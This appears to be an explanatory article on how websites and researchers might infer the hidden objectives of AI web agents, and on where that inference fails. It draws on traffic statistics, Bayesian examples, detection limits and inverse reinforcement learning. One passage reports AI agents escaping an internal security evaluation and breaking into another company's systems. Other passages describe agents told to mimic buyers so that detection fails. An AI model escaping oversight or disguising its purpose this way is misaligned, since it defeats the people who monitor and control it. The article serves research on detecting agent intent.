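# Inferring the Objectives of AI Agents from Their Web Behaviour When Their Configuration Is Hidden

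## What a website can see of an AI agent and what stays hidden

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and passes it to other software to carry out. On the web, the agent observes pages and does what any visitor can do, such as opening an address, clicking, scrolling or typing. The website receives these actions and can record them. A record of the actions, whoever holds it, is the agent's trace. The instructions behind the actions normally stay with the people and companies that run the agent. Inferring an agent's objective means using the trace to work out what the behaviour was for.

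A web server could log the same request from agents with different objectives. Suppose an agent opens the pricing page of an online shop, reads it and leaves. It may be comparing prices for someone who wants to buy, checking them every morning for a competitor, collecting text for a search index, or finding out which goods are worth ordering with a stolen card. A larger program may also have sent it to fetch only this page, in which case even the agent's full instructions would not reveal the purpose of the visit.

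Automated visits make up a large part of web traffic, but estimates of their share vary. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) puts them at more than half of the traffic reaching sites on the company's network, with AI agents as the fastest-growing part. In June its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had posted a figure of 57.4% for web-page requests, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). The bot-detection firm DataDome found 26.5% across more than 75,000 customer sites in the year to June 2026, as Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) reports. The two companies have different customers, and DataDome's figure covers all requests, not just those for pages. Agents that drive a browser are still a small part of either total. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering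 your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded 58.2 million requests from them in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August, compared with nearly 25 billion from all AI crawlers and agents over the quarter.

### From the user's request to the server log

Suppose the agent on the pricing page works for a buyer. The buyer is the user, the person whose request the agent is carrying out, and has typed something like "Find a coffee grinder under 150 dollars that will arrive before Friday." This request specifies the product, the budget and the deadline. It may leave out the reason, such as a birthday, in which case the reason isn't recorded anywhere in the system.

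The user's request goes to the operator, the person or organisation that deploys and configures the agent. The operator has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the request and that the visited sites do not see. It might tell the model to prefer certain shops or to ask before paying. The agent's configuration includes the system prompt, the user's request, the tools the model may call, its memory of earlier sessions, any schedule it runs on, and any fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts the model to a job.

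An orchestrating program may then split the work, with one agent for each shop and another to compare the results. Agents differ in how much they learn about the overall task. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer et al., 2026) places instructions to agents on a continuum from vague guidance, such as "be helpful", to dictating an exact text, place and time. An agent near the dictated end may receive an address and the words "return the price".

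Next the model chooses a step. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the model takes in the current state, reasons about what to do, selects an action and uses the result in the following round. The model reads and acts on the page only through a harness, the software that shows it pages and turns its output into clicks and keystrokes. Some harnesses send the model screenshots, while others send the page's underlying code or its accessibility tree, a compact list of buttons, links and text fields with their labels.

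An agent's harness affects its logged behaviour in ways unrelated to its objective. If delivery times are below the visible part of a page, an agent that works from screenshots has to scroll to find them, while one that reads the page's code may not need to. An analyst who treated scrolling as a sign of interest would conclude that the first agent was more interested, even though both had the same task.

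Finally, the browser opens an encrypted connection and sends the request to the shop's server, which returns the page and records the request in its log. The browser may run on the user's own computer or in a data centre. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that also holds the user's data, according to Meta (2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the machine is in Meta's cloud and that the user can watch its browser at work. The buyer's home internet provider therefore carries the traffic between the buyer and Meta, but not the traffic between Muse and the shop. The shop sees the address of a data centre. Help Net Security reports that 99.3% of Muse's requests in DataDome's sample came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure.

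| Stage | What this stage settles | What the site sees | What a network provider sees | What the model's provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The errand and its limits | Nothing | Nothing readable | The request as the operator passes it on |
| System prompt | Standing rules and preferences | Nothing | Nothing readable | All of it |
| Orchestrating program | Which agent does which part | Nothing directly | At most, bursts of traffic | Whatever the program writes into each prompt |
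| Model | The next action | The action, once the harness carries it out | Nothing readable | Input and output |
| Harness | How the page looks to the model; how a click happens | Timing, mouse and keyboard events | Timing and volume | The version of the page sent to the model |
| Browser | Connection settings and headers | All that it sends | Network addresses, usually the site's name, timing, volume | Nothing, unless it also hosts the browser |
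| Server | The page returned and the log kept | Everything | Timing and volume | Whatever the harness passes back |

One company often fills several of the observer roles that the table lists separately. Meta fills nearly all of them for Muse, since it supplies the model, configures the agent and hosts its browser. When an operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines, no model provider observes the agent. A company such as Cloudflare, which receives traffic on behalf of its customers, reads requests much as the site does. Cloudflare does this for more than 20% of the web, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. It can notice that one visitor opened the pricing pages of thirty shops in a row, while each shop sees a single visit. Even when traffic is encrypted, its timing and volume carry some information. Kang and colleagues cite a system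 called AgentPrint that uses them to identify agents from the traffic between user and agent.

### What a trace contains

A site can record a visit through its server, which can log the requests that arrive, and through a script in the page, which can log what happens between them. To study agents, Kang and colleagues built a test website that does both, which shows roughly how much a site can collect if its operator is determined.

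For each request, the server recorded the requested address, the size of any data sent with it and the time taken to answer. It also recorded the headers and their order. Headers are short lines sent with a request that can hold the browser's name, the preceding page and any cookie. The server also kept the list of encryption methods that the browser offered when opening the encrypted connection. The page script logged key presses, mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, changes to text fields and the moment when the visitor left. It recorded the time of each event and, for most events, the part of the page involved. It sampled the mouse at most once every 16 milliseconds. It sent its records in batches, mostly at the end of a page, so that its own messages would not mix with the agent's requests.

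A site receives the text an agent types once the agent submits it, but there may be few or no keystrokes to record. Two of the agent frameworks in these tests, AutoGen and Skyvern, submitted text with almost no key presses because their automation software acts directly on the page's elements. Some visitors also don't run the script. Help Net Security notes that requests to a site's data interfaces may never execute it, which leaves only the server log. Regularities in such records can identify the model or harness behind a session, but the session's purpose is a separate question.

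Some visitors also identify themselves by name. OpenAI uses GPTBot for the crawler that gathers training data, OAI-SearchBot for the one that serves its search results, and ChatGPT-User for visits triggered by a user's question. OpenAI states that it does not use ChatGPT-User for automatic crawling. Google uses Google-Agent for agents that run on its infrastructure and act at a user's request. These names come closest to a declared purpose, but they identify only the general type of visit, such as one made for a user, and not what the user asked for.

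They are also easy to copy, and an agent that drives a regular browser need not carry one. Web Bot Auth, a scheme under which agents sign their requests cryptographically, makes imitation harder, but half of Muse's requests on DataDome's network on 10 November 2026 had no signature, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. A valid signature also shows only who sent a request, not why. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, published by Cloudflare in July 2026, proposes a header in which the operator declares what it will do with the content, from storing nothing to reproducing it in full, though the site would have to trust that declaration.

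However thorough the logging, some things stay outside it unless the agent happens to type them into a form or the operator discloses them:

- the wording of the user's request and of the system prompt
- the model's reasoning, including the actions it considered and dropped
- the agent's memory, and the tools it used away from the site
- visits to other sites, apart from the preceding page where the browser names it
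- the orchestrating program and the other agents working for it
- what anyone does with the information afterwards

The last item matters most for the pricing page. Comparing prices, watching a competitor and building an index all begin with reading the page, and they differ in what happens later, on a computer the website can't observe.

### Whose objective

"The agent's objective" can mean at least four things. It can mean the user's request, or the operator's standing instructions, which apply to every user. It can also mean the purpose of a wider plan that the agent carries out one part of and may have no information about. Finally, it can mean the dispositions the model acquired in training and brings to every job, such as a habit of checking its work or a tendency to keep going when it meets an obstacle.

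A single session can reflect objectives from the user, the operator and the model, and these may conflict. Suppose a buyer wants the cheapest grinder. The operator earns a commission from some shops and has instructed the model to try those first. The operator is also building a price database, so its orchestrating program makes every shopping agent open the full price list, whatever the user asked for. The model also has a habit of checking totals twice. The shop logs a visit to the price list, a look at one grinder and two loads of the basket page. The agent looked at the grinder for the buyer, opened the price list for the database and loaded the basket page a second time out of habit. It came to this shop before a cheaper one because of the commission. The shop's log doesn't show which of these reasons lay behind each request.

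These sources of an agent's objective can overlap. An operator can fine-tune a preference into a model, creating a trained disposition that acts like an instruction. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore count fine-tuning and live feedback, along with the system prompt, among the private ways to configure an agent.

A site can correctly identify an agent's software and still not know whose objective to infer, because the user and operator may be the same person or have several companies between them. Cloudflare marks the bots in its public directory as "direct" where the operator controls them and "intermediary" where end users can. It lists its own browser service, which customers use for screenshots, data extraction and AI agents, as intermediary, so a visit identified as Cloudflare's serves a customer's purpose. Lee and Becker write that the visitor to a site increasingly "isn't run by the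 company that built it", since one platform may run automations for thousands of operators.

### Why the inference matters

A shop may welcome one visit to its pricing page and object to an identical visit made for a different purpose. Lee and Becker's classification has separate categories for agents acting on a person's behalf, search crawlers, and data collection, which includes price scraping and competitive intelligence. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 its default for new domains would block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements but allow search crawlers, reasoning that an advertisement signals a page meant for people. Cloudflare's scheme assigns purposes to bots it already tracks, but even a tracked bot can have several purposes. Crawlers that combine search, training and agent use make up over 36% of the crawler activity that Cloudflare sorts by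 purpose, and Weiss and colleagues concede that site owners cannot tell what a given visit from one of these crawlers is for.

HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* compares a consumer's shopping assistant with an automated fraud operation, each browsing quickly and checking out: "The behavior is identical. The intent is not." This is a vendor's claim about a short stretch of behaviour. A longer record may separate the two, which is why Help Net Security advises looking at the sequence, speed, volume and context of a visitor's actions. Most visits, though, give a website little evidence of intent. In HUMAN's figures for October 2026, reported by Search Engine Journal, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout and payment pages. Even a request for a checkout page does not mean that anyone placed an order. Akamai (2026), which also carries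 web traffic, predicts that shopping by agents will grow only where merchants can verify whom an agent represents and what it may do.

In July 2026, according to Observer, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after escaping an internal OpenAI security evaluation. Investigators of such a break-in have to establish whether a person ordered it, instructions written for another purpose led to it, or the model did it unprompted, but the attacked servers may hold much the same record in each case.

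Researchers have a different problem, because many of their tools treat behaviour as evidence of what a visitor wants. A click model, for instance, is a statistical model that estimates from many clicks how relevant people found each search result. It assumes a coherent user behind every click, as Zerhoudi and colleagues point out, and personalisation systems also assume that the user's preferences are stable. Treating behaviour as evidence is reasonable with human visitors, because reading takes time and a person who stays on a page has probably given up something else to do so.

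An agent can easily open another page, and its next session may serve a different user. PPC Land's *ai agent traffic dips in may but blocking rates keep climbing* gives the example of a price-comparison agent that views one product listing 40 times in an hour, which standard analytics reports show the same way as 40 separate human visits. A shop that read those views as demand might raise the price or order more stock because of one agent's task. Better filtering would remove some of this error, but Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that part of it is permanent, because any action an agent takes could have come from a hidden instruction.

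## Theory: why one action fits many hidden instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues developed their argument using Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. Every account belongs to an AI agent, and people take part only through the agents they configure. An observer therefore knows that an agent wrote each post, but not whether the agent chose to write it through its own reasoning or followed a private instruction. Autonomy attribution means deciding between these two explanations. It is a narrower task than inferring an agent's objective, but much of the same reasoning applies.

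### The conjecture

Each post *p* has a hidden indicator, *z*, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a person directed it. Real instructions lie on a continuum between these extremes, but an observer who can't tell the extremes apart can't make finer distinctions either. The observer sees the post's text, its timing, the community it appeared in, and the votes and replies it received. Zerhoudi and colleagues conjecture that this information does not identify *z* for an individual post if operators can give their agents any private instructions before the observation begins.

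Here, a quantity is "identifiable" if an observer could recover it from unlimited data of the kind in question. This requires different values to produce different probabilities for what the observer sees.

The argument for the conjecture is that an operator could have instructed an agent to write any post that it wrote autonomously. Suppose an agent posts about tomato blight in a gardening community at three in the afternoon. An operator could have told it to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time, or could have dictated the text word for word. The votes and replies come from other agents, which see the same post whether or not an operator was involved and so have no reason to react differently. The record therefore fits both values of *z*.

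The construction also works on other sites and for questions about purpose. For example, a competitor could have told its own agent to open the same pages in a shop as any given buyer's agent, in the same order, and return the prices.

The boundary between 0 and 1 is partly a matter of definition. An operator may write "you love gardening" in the system prompt and let the agent choose to post about tomatoes. Someone has to decide whether that post counts as directed before anyone can measure how well a method detects direction. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) raises the same difficulty about software that tries to detect AI-written essays. A student may write every sentence from an AI-generated outline, or supply the argument and let a model write the sentences. A detector can be very accurate by one definition of "AI-written" and still be useless to a teacher who uses another.

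### Possible and probable

The construction shows that an explanation involving direction is always available, but not that it is as probable as the alternative. To compare them, an observer needs the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability of seeing the trace if that hypothesis is true. Dividing one likelihood by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

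For a directed post, the likelihood is a sum over all the instructions that operators might give:

P(post | directed) = sum of P(instruction) × P(post | instruction)

Zerhoudi and colleagues' construction guarantees that at least one term in this sum is above zero, but the total can be far larger or smaller than the probability that an autonomous agent would write the same post. In an invented example, if one in 1,000 autonomous posts praises a certain new cryptocurrency and one in 20 directed posts does, the likelihood ratio is 50 in favour of direction. An observer who had put the chance of direction at 10% should raise it to about 85% after seeing such a post, even though an autonomous agent could have written it.

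Schnell points out that Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly 1 only if the observation was impossible under every rival. The construction therefore rules out certainty that the agent acted autonomously, because some instruction could always have produced the post. It doesn't rule out certainty that an operator directed the agent, but that takes an operator who wants to be found out. Such an operator could lodge a random 40-digit number with a notary in the morning and have the agent post it in the afternoon, and almost nobody would then believe that the agent had come up with the number unprompted.

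### The pricing page, with numbers

The table applies Bayes' rule to the visit to an online shop's pricing page. Each purpose has a prior, which is its probability before the visit. The rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood of the observed action given that purpose, then divides by the total of these products so that the results, called posteriors, add up to 1. All the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

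| Purpose of the visit | Prior | Likelihood of opening the page | Posterior | Likelihood of then starting checkout | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.605 | 0.20 | 0.842 |
| Watching a competitor | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.266 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Indexing | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Fraud | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.039 | 0.50 | 0.136 |

For the buyer, the product is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. The other three products are 0.2375, 0.08 and 0.035, which brings the total to 0.8925, so the buyer's updated probability is 0.54 / 0.8925 = 0.605. None of the four probabilities changes by as much as two percentage points, because an agent with any of these purposes would probably open the page.

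Now suppose the agent puts a coffee grinder in the basket and starts to check out. With these numbers, about 14% of the visits that open the page get that far, which is close to the share of agent visits that went beyond browsing in a real sample. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that the security firm Cequence examined 281,627 agent visits in October and found that about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account.

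Starting checkout nearly rules out the competitor and the indexer. It raises the probability of a genuine purchase to 84%, but also more than triples the probability of fraud, to almost 14%. The odds that the agent is a buyer rather than a fraudster fall from about 15 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

A further action could reverse the odds. Suppose the agent tries four different cards within a minute, and 40% of fraudulent agents at this stage would do so but only 1% of buyers' agents would. The odds would then be about 6.5 to 1 in favour of fraud.

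Repetition can make the evidence overwhelming. Help Net Security describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one week from traffic using the name of a well-known consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The marketplace could infer little from a single failed sign-in, since people forget their passwords, but hundreds of thousands of failures without one success are hard to reconcile with shopping. The traffic came from an operation testing stolen passwords.

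The result also depends on the priors. If fraudsters favoured this shop, so that fraud had a prior of 0.20 and buying 0.45, the probability of fraud after the agent opened the page and started checkout would be 46% instead of 14%. Schnell gives a similar example with a detector that is right about 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, about 16% of those it flags are AI-written, compared with 95% if half are.

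A shop can base its priors on traffic statistics, but these go out of date quickly. Weiss and colleagues report that, among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare identifies, the share of requests made for AI training rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026.

Likelihoods are harder to obtain. A shop could estimate them by running its own agents with known instructions and counting what they do, but it would need many runs for each instruction because agents' behaviour varies. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) notes that agents with the same starting point may take different routes to the same goal, with one searching three sources and another ten. The counts would also apply only to the models, harnesses and instructions the shop had tried.

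The calculation also divides all the probability among the listed purposes. Checking whether the shop works for blind customers isn't on the list, so the calculation would count a visit by an agent doing that towards one of the four listed purposes.

### When the trace carries no evidence

Suppose the competitor tells its agent to behave exactly as a buyer's agent would, including how often it fills a basket and abandons it. Every possible trace then has the same probability under both purposes, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. The shop's initial odds of 2.4 to 1 for a buyer over a competitor would be unchanged even after a thousand visits.

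This condition is much stronger than what Zerhoudi and colleagues' construction establishes, which is that each trace could have come from some instruction, possibly a different one for each trace. For the ratio to be 1 everywhere, the competitor's instructions taken together must produce the full range of behaviour of the buyer's agent, with the same frequencies.

Between complete disguise and none there is a scale. Statisticians use a measure called total variation, TV for short. It is 0 if two sources produce every output with the same probability and 1 if they have no outputs in common. When the two sources are equally likely beforehand, Schnell shows, the lowest average error that any method can achieve is

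½ × (1 − TV)

At a total variation (TV) distance of 0, the best method does no better than tossing a coin. Its error rate falls to 20% at a TV of 0.6 and reaches zero only at 1. Improving an algorithm can bring its error rate closer to these limits but not below them.

How well an objective can be disguised depends partly on what it is. Someone who only wants to read prices loses little by reading them the way a buyer would. An operation testing stolen passwords has to try a great many of them, which few customers do. Resale is somewhere in between. In the Akamai post *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, Maynard writes that an agent buying sneakers for a customer and a reseller's bot imitating one "can look remarkably similar". If they are only similar, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 but not exactly 1.

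Small differences can add up over many observations. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) studied this for machine-written text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing is 0.1, even the best possible detector is barely better than chance on one sample. But if all the samples come from the same source, enough of them will reveal whether it is human or machine, unless TV is exactly 0. The number needed grows with 1/TV², so reducing TV from 0.1 to 0.01 means about a hundred times as many samples are needed. One of their examples is a Twitter account whose many posts are all written by a person or all by a bot.

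Chakraborty and colleagues' result suggests a narrower claim than Zerhoudi and colleagues' statement that no amount of data can remove the uncertainty about agents. A shop that watches one agent over a hundred visits can accumulate evidence about its purpose if the purpose stays the same and the behaviour differs at all from a buyer's. Posts on Moltbook are a harder case, because an operator may dictate one post and leave the next to the agent. Each post then has its own value of *z*, so later posts don't add evidence about the first.

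Even the easier case is difficult in practice. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that Chakraborty and colleagues assume that both distributions are known and that the samples are independent. But a shop knows neither distribution exactly, and visits by an agent with a memory depend on one another.

A website can also test an agent. Schnell contrasts a detector, which sees only the finished essay, with an examiner, who can question the student and choose each new question based on the last answer. A shop could leave the delivery date off the page and see whether the agent asks for it. A buyer with a deadline would want the date, but a price collector might not. Such a test can increase the TV between two purposes. It fails against an agent instructed to respond to anything the shop does as a buyer's agent would.

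### Divided work

When several agents share a task, even an agent's full instruction may not reveal the purpose.

Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that analyses the user's query, makes a plan and creates sub-agents to search in parallel. Each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. In one test, Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. For a query like this, a sub-agent might receive only the instruction "List the directors of this company." An investor could want the complete list, and so could someone preparing fraudulent emails to directors. The sub-agent does the same harmless job for both, and its instruction and reasoning could be identical.

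The reason can be written in one line. Let *G* be the purpose of the whole plan, *I* the instruction that the sub-agent receives and *T* its trace. If the purpose affects the trace only through the instruction, then

P(*G* | *I*, *T*) = P(*G* | *I*)

If an observer already knows the instruction, the trace adds nothing about the purpose behind it. To infer the purpose, the observer has to learn from another source how often each purpose gives rise to such an instruction.

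Whether the equation applies depends on how the developer built the system. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which describes agents that turn a physics theory into computer-checked proofs, a sub-agent cannot see the orchestrating agent's conversation and works only from the instructions, notes and files it receives. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), by contrast, the main program breaks a task into subtasks and gives each subtask's orchestrator the original task as well as its own part.

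An agent that knows the whole task may carry out the details differently. If it has read that the list of directors is for a study of their education, it may also open their biographies, and the trace then contains some information about the purpose.

Sometimes an observer can see the purpose only by combining the traces of many agents. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports simulated debates in which each agent's messages looked like ordinary opinions. But adding 80 agents that argued against the prevailing view raised the share of "against" positions by 12.5% on abortion and 33.2% on capitalism. Even combined traces may not reveal the purpose, since a thorough buyer and a competitor building a database could both open thirty price lists in a row.

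### Fast reactions and leaked text

Zerhoudi and colleagues make an exception for timing. They argue that if an agent responds to an unforeseen, verifiable event sooner than a person could write and send an instruction, the response is more likely to be autonomous, while a slow response proves nothing either way.

A fast response makes a live instruction from a person very unlikely. It doesn't exclude an instruction from last week, such as "whenever this shop changes a price, open the page at once," or one from an orchestrating program, which can write and send instructions faster than any person. Their conjecture is about instructions that operators give in advance, so a fast response doesn't count against it.

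A fast response can make autonomy less likely. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that an agent is acting autonomously, 30% that it is following a standing instruction and 20% that a person is directing it live. A response within five seconds rules out live direction. If autonomous agents and agents with standing instructions are equally likely to respond that fast, the probability of autonomy rises to 62.5%. But operators who write standing instructions about news or prices often want speed. If their agents are twice as likely as autonomous agents to respond within five seconds, the probability of autonomy falls to about 45%.

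The other kind of partial evidence is leaked text, in which an agent reveals part of its configuration, such as its operator's name or a phrase from the system prompt. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat such leaks as a possible sign of direction and say that their absence proves nothing.

The arithmetic mostly supports them. If 5% of directed posts contain a leak and 1% of autonomous ones do, a leak makes the odds that a post was directed five times as high. Finding no leak multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which is too small a change to matter. The content of the leak matters too. An operator's name shows only that the agent has an operator, which is true of every agent on Moltbook, whereas the words "post this at 3 pm" would show that somebody ordered that post. An operator who knows that observers look for leaks could also have the agent fake one.

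### Why groups are easier than individuals

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that populations of agents can still be compared when individual posts can't be attributed. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For *n* independent observations between 0 and 1, as Zhang (2019), in *Concentration of measure*, states it, the average lies within

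√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05. With 100 observations the margin is then about 14 percentage points, and with 18,750, the size of one of the groups that Zerhoudi and colleagues compared, it is about 1 point. With a single observation the formula gives 136 points, which is wider than the whole range from 0 to 100 and so says nothing.

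The inequality applies to averages of observable traits, such as the share of agents that post at night. To estimate the share of directed agents from such an average, the observer needs outside information. Suppose studies of agents with known instructions show that 30% of directed agents and 10% of autonomous ones have a certain habit, and 16% of a large population has it. The share of directed agents is then (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 30%. An error of 1 point in the 16% would shift this result by 5 points. Only 56% of the agents with the habit are directed, so the observer would know the population fairly well but could say little about any one agent.

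The estimate depends heavily on those two known rates. If 14% of autonomous agents had the habit instead of 10%, the share of directed agents would be 12.5%. If both kinds of agent had it equally often, the formula would divide by zero, so perfect imitation makes group estimates impossible as well as individual ones.

The observations must also be independent, which is doubtful on a platform where one operator can run many copies of the same agent. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 32.9% of posts were duplicates. If 18,750 agents were copies of only 100 configurations, the margin of error would be about 14 points instead of about 1.

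The largest gap is the lack of an independent record of which agents a person directed. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted agents by five platform signals, including a verified email address and a reputation score. These signals can show that well-verified accounts behave differently from poorly verified ones, but not that either group acts more autonomously.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) shows how much the choice of label can matter. It applied two timing rules to the same sample of about 10,700 agents. The first flagged 8.8% as potentially human-controlled because they met at least three of four criteria, such as rarely posting at night or falling silent for more than 12 hours. The second counted 20.1% as human-influenced because their posting times were very irregular. Hoeffding's margin for a sample of this size is about 1.3 points, so the 11-point gap comes from the rules rather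 than chance. A larger sample would not show which rule is closer to the truth, but experiments in which researchers know which agents a person prompted could. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), whose own classification lacks this information, suggests such experiments.

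## Theory: what unlimited behavioural data reveals about a reward function

If a website's operator could observe one agent forever, with the same objective on every visit, the operator would eventually know how often the agent takes each action on each page. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from these frequencies a reward function, which expresses in numbers how much the agent values each step. Most theorems in this field assume unlimited data, so more visits of the same kind could not remove whatever ambiguity remains.

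### A shop with three pages

The theory describes an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each step gives a reward, and a discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

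For example, suppose an agent visits a shop with a home page, a product page and a checkout. From the home page, it can open the product page or reload. From the product page, it can go back or go to the checkout, which completes a purchase and ends the visit. The purchase earns 10, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the home page, the purchase comes on the second step, so it is discounted once and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Reloading first would reduce this to 8.1, so the optimal policy is to open the product page and buy.

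Reinforcement learning finds a policy that maximises given rewards. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the agent open the product page and buy, and looks for rewards that would make this behaviour optimal. A reward of 10 for the purchase fits, but so does 1 or 1,000. A reward of 0 for every step also fits, because all actions are then equally good. The same is true of any constant reward if the process never ends.

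Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy. They showed that a given policy is optimal under exactly those rewards that make its action in every state worth at least as much as each alternative. To choose among these rewards, they suggested the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is convenient, but the behaviour does not show that the agent's own reward has the widest margin.

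### Potential shaping

Some of the rewards that fit look like quite different objectives. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a way to construct them. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, with 0 for a state that ends the visit. Then change the reward for each step to

R′ = R + γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

The agent now gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The first step adds γΦ(second) − Φ(first). The second step adds γΦ(third) − Φ(second), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(third) − γΦ(second), so the γΦ(second) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, and by the end of the visit only −Φ(first) is left. Every route from the same starting state changes in value by this same amount, so the best route does not change.

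In the shop, let Φ be 5 for the product page and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home page to product page | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Product page to checkout | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Product page back to home page | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Reloading the home page | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |

The shaped version is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 from the home page, the same as the original. An agent that is apparently rewarded for viewing products therefore acts exactly like one rewarded only for buying. If the product page had a potential of 10, the agent would receive 9 for viewing the product and nothing for buying it, but would still buy it.

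Opening the product page and then going back yields a total discounted reward of 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, because going back carries a penalty of 5. Without that penalty, going back and forth forever would be worth about 23.7, and the agent would never buy.

The charge also explains why shaping doesn't make a buyer look like a price collector. A price collector earns something for reading the page and loses nothing by leaving, so it has no reason to continue to the checkout. Shaping is a problem for an observer who wants to know which step the agent values, or how it would behave in a shop that worked differently.

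Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards can be indistinguishable from one that has the original rewards but starts with different estimates of its actions' value. However rich the data, behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this general result partly to economists, who study how to infer preferences from choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones.

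### What a change of environment can settle

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that further experiments can remove from representational ambiguity, which nothing can remove. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each only changes the units, and a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour in any number of environments.

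The other kind, experimental ambiguity, comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* that lies on the way. Moving the walls so that *y* is no longer on the way shows which is true. Another maze, in which *x* is far away and *y* is near, shows how much the agent values one relative to the other.

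An observer who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments to infer an agent's rewards. In Amin and Singh's method, the observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to find the best and worst states. The observer then offers each remaining state against a gamble between those two and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Fewer than 30 experiments would place 1,000 states on a scale from worst to best with an error of 1%. Amin and Singh call such control unrealistic, and they assume that the agent behaves optimally and that rewards depend only on the state it reaches. In simulations where the observer could only move the walls of a maze, and rewards went up to 10, the best result from a single maze had an error of more than 5, though repeated experiments reduced it.

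Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, needed only two environments but made a stronger assumption about the agent. Their agent is entropy-regularised, meaning it gets a bonus for varying its choices. It tries every action now and then, and takes better actions more often according to a known formula, so its mistakes show how much better one action is than another. A constant reward would make such an agent click at random. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore object that the standard example of the constant reward is misleading, since it works for some models of the agent and not for others.

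Observing the agent in one environment is still not enough to determine its reward function. In a shop with three pages and two actions on each, a reward function has six numbers. The agent's click frequencies supply only three, because the two frequencies on each page add up to 1. The other three, one for each page, remain undetermined and correspond to the potentials. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward becomes identifiable, up to a constant, if the observer also sees the agent act on the same reward with a different discount factor or in an environment that differs enough in where the actions lead. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the measured frequencies can become large errors in the inferred reward.

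Breaking a link can distinguish two agents that behave identically in the working shop. Suppose the link to the product page now only reloads the home page. An agent rewarded for purchases gains nothing by clicking it, so it clicks the link and the reload button equally often. An agent that receives a reward of 4.5 for clicking the link prefers the link.

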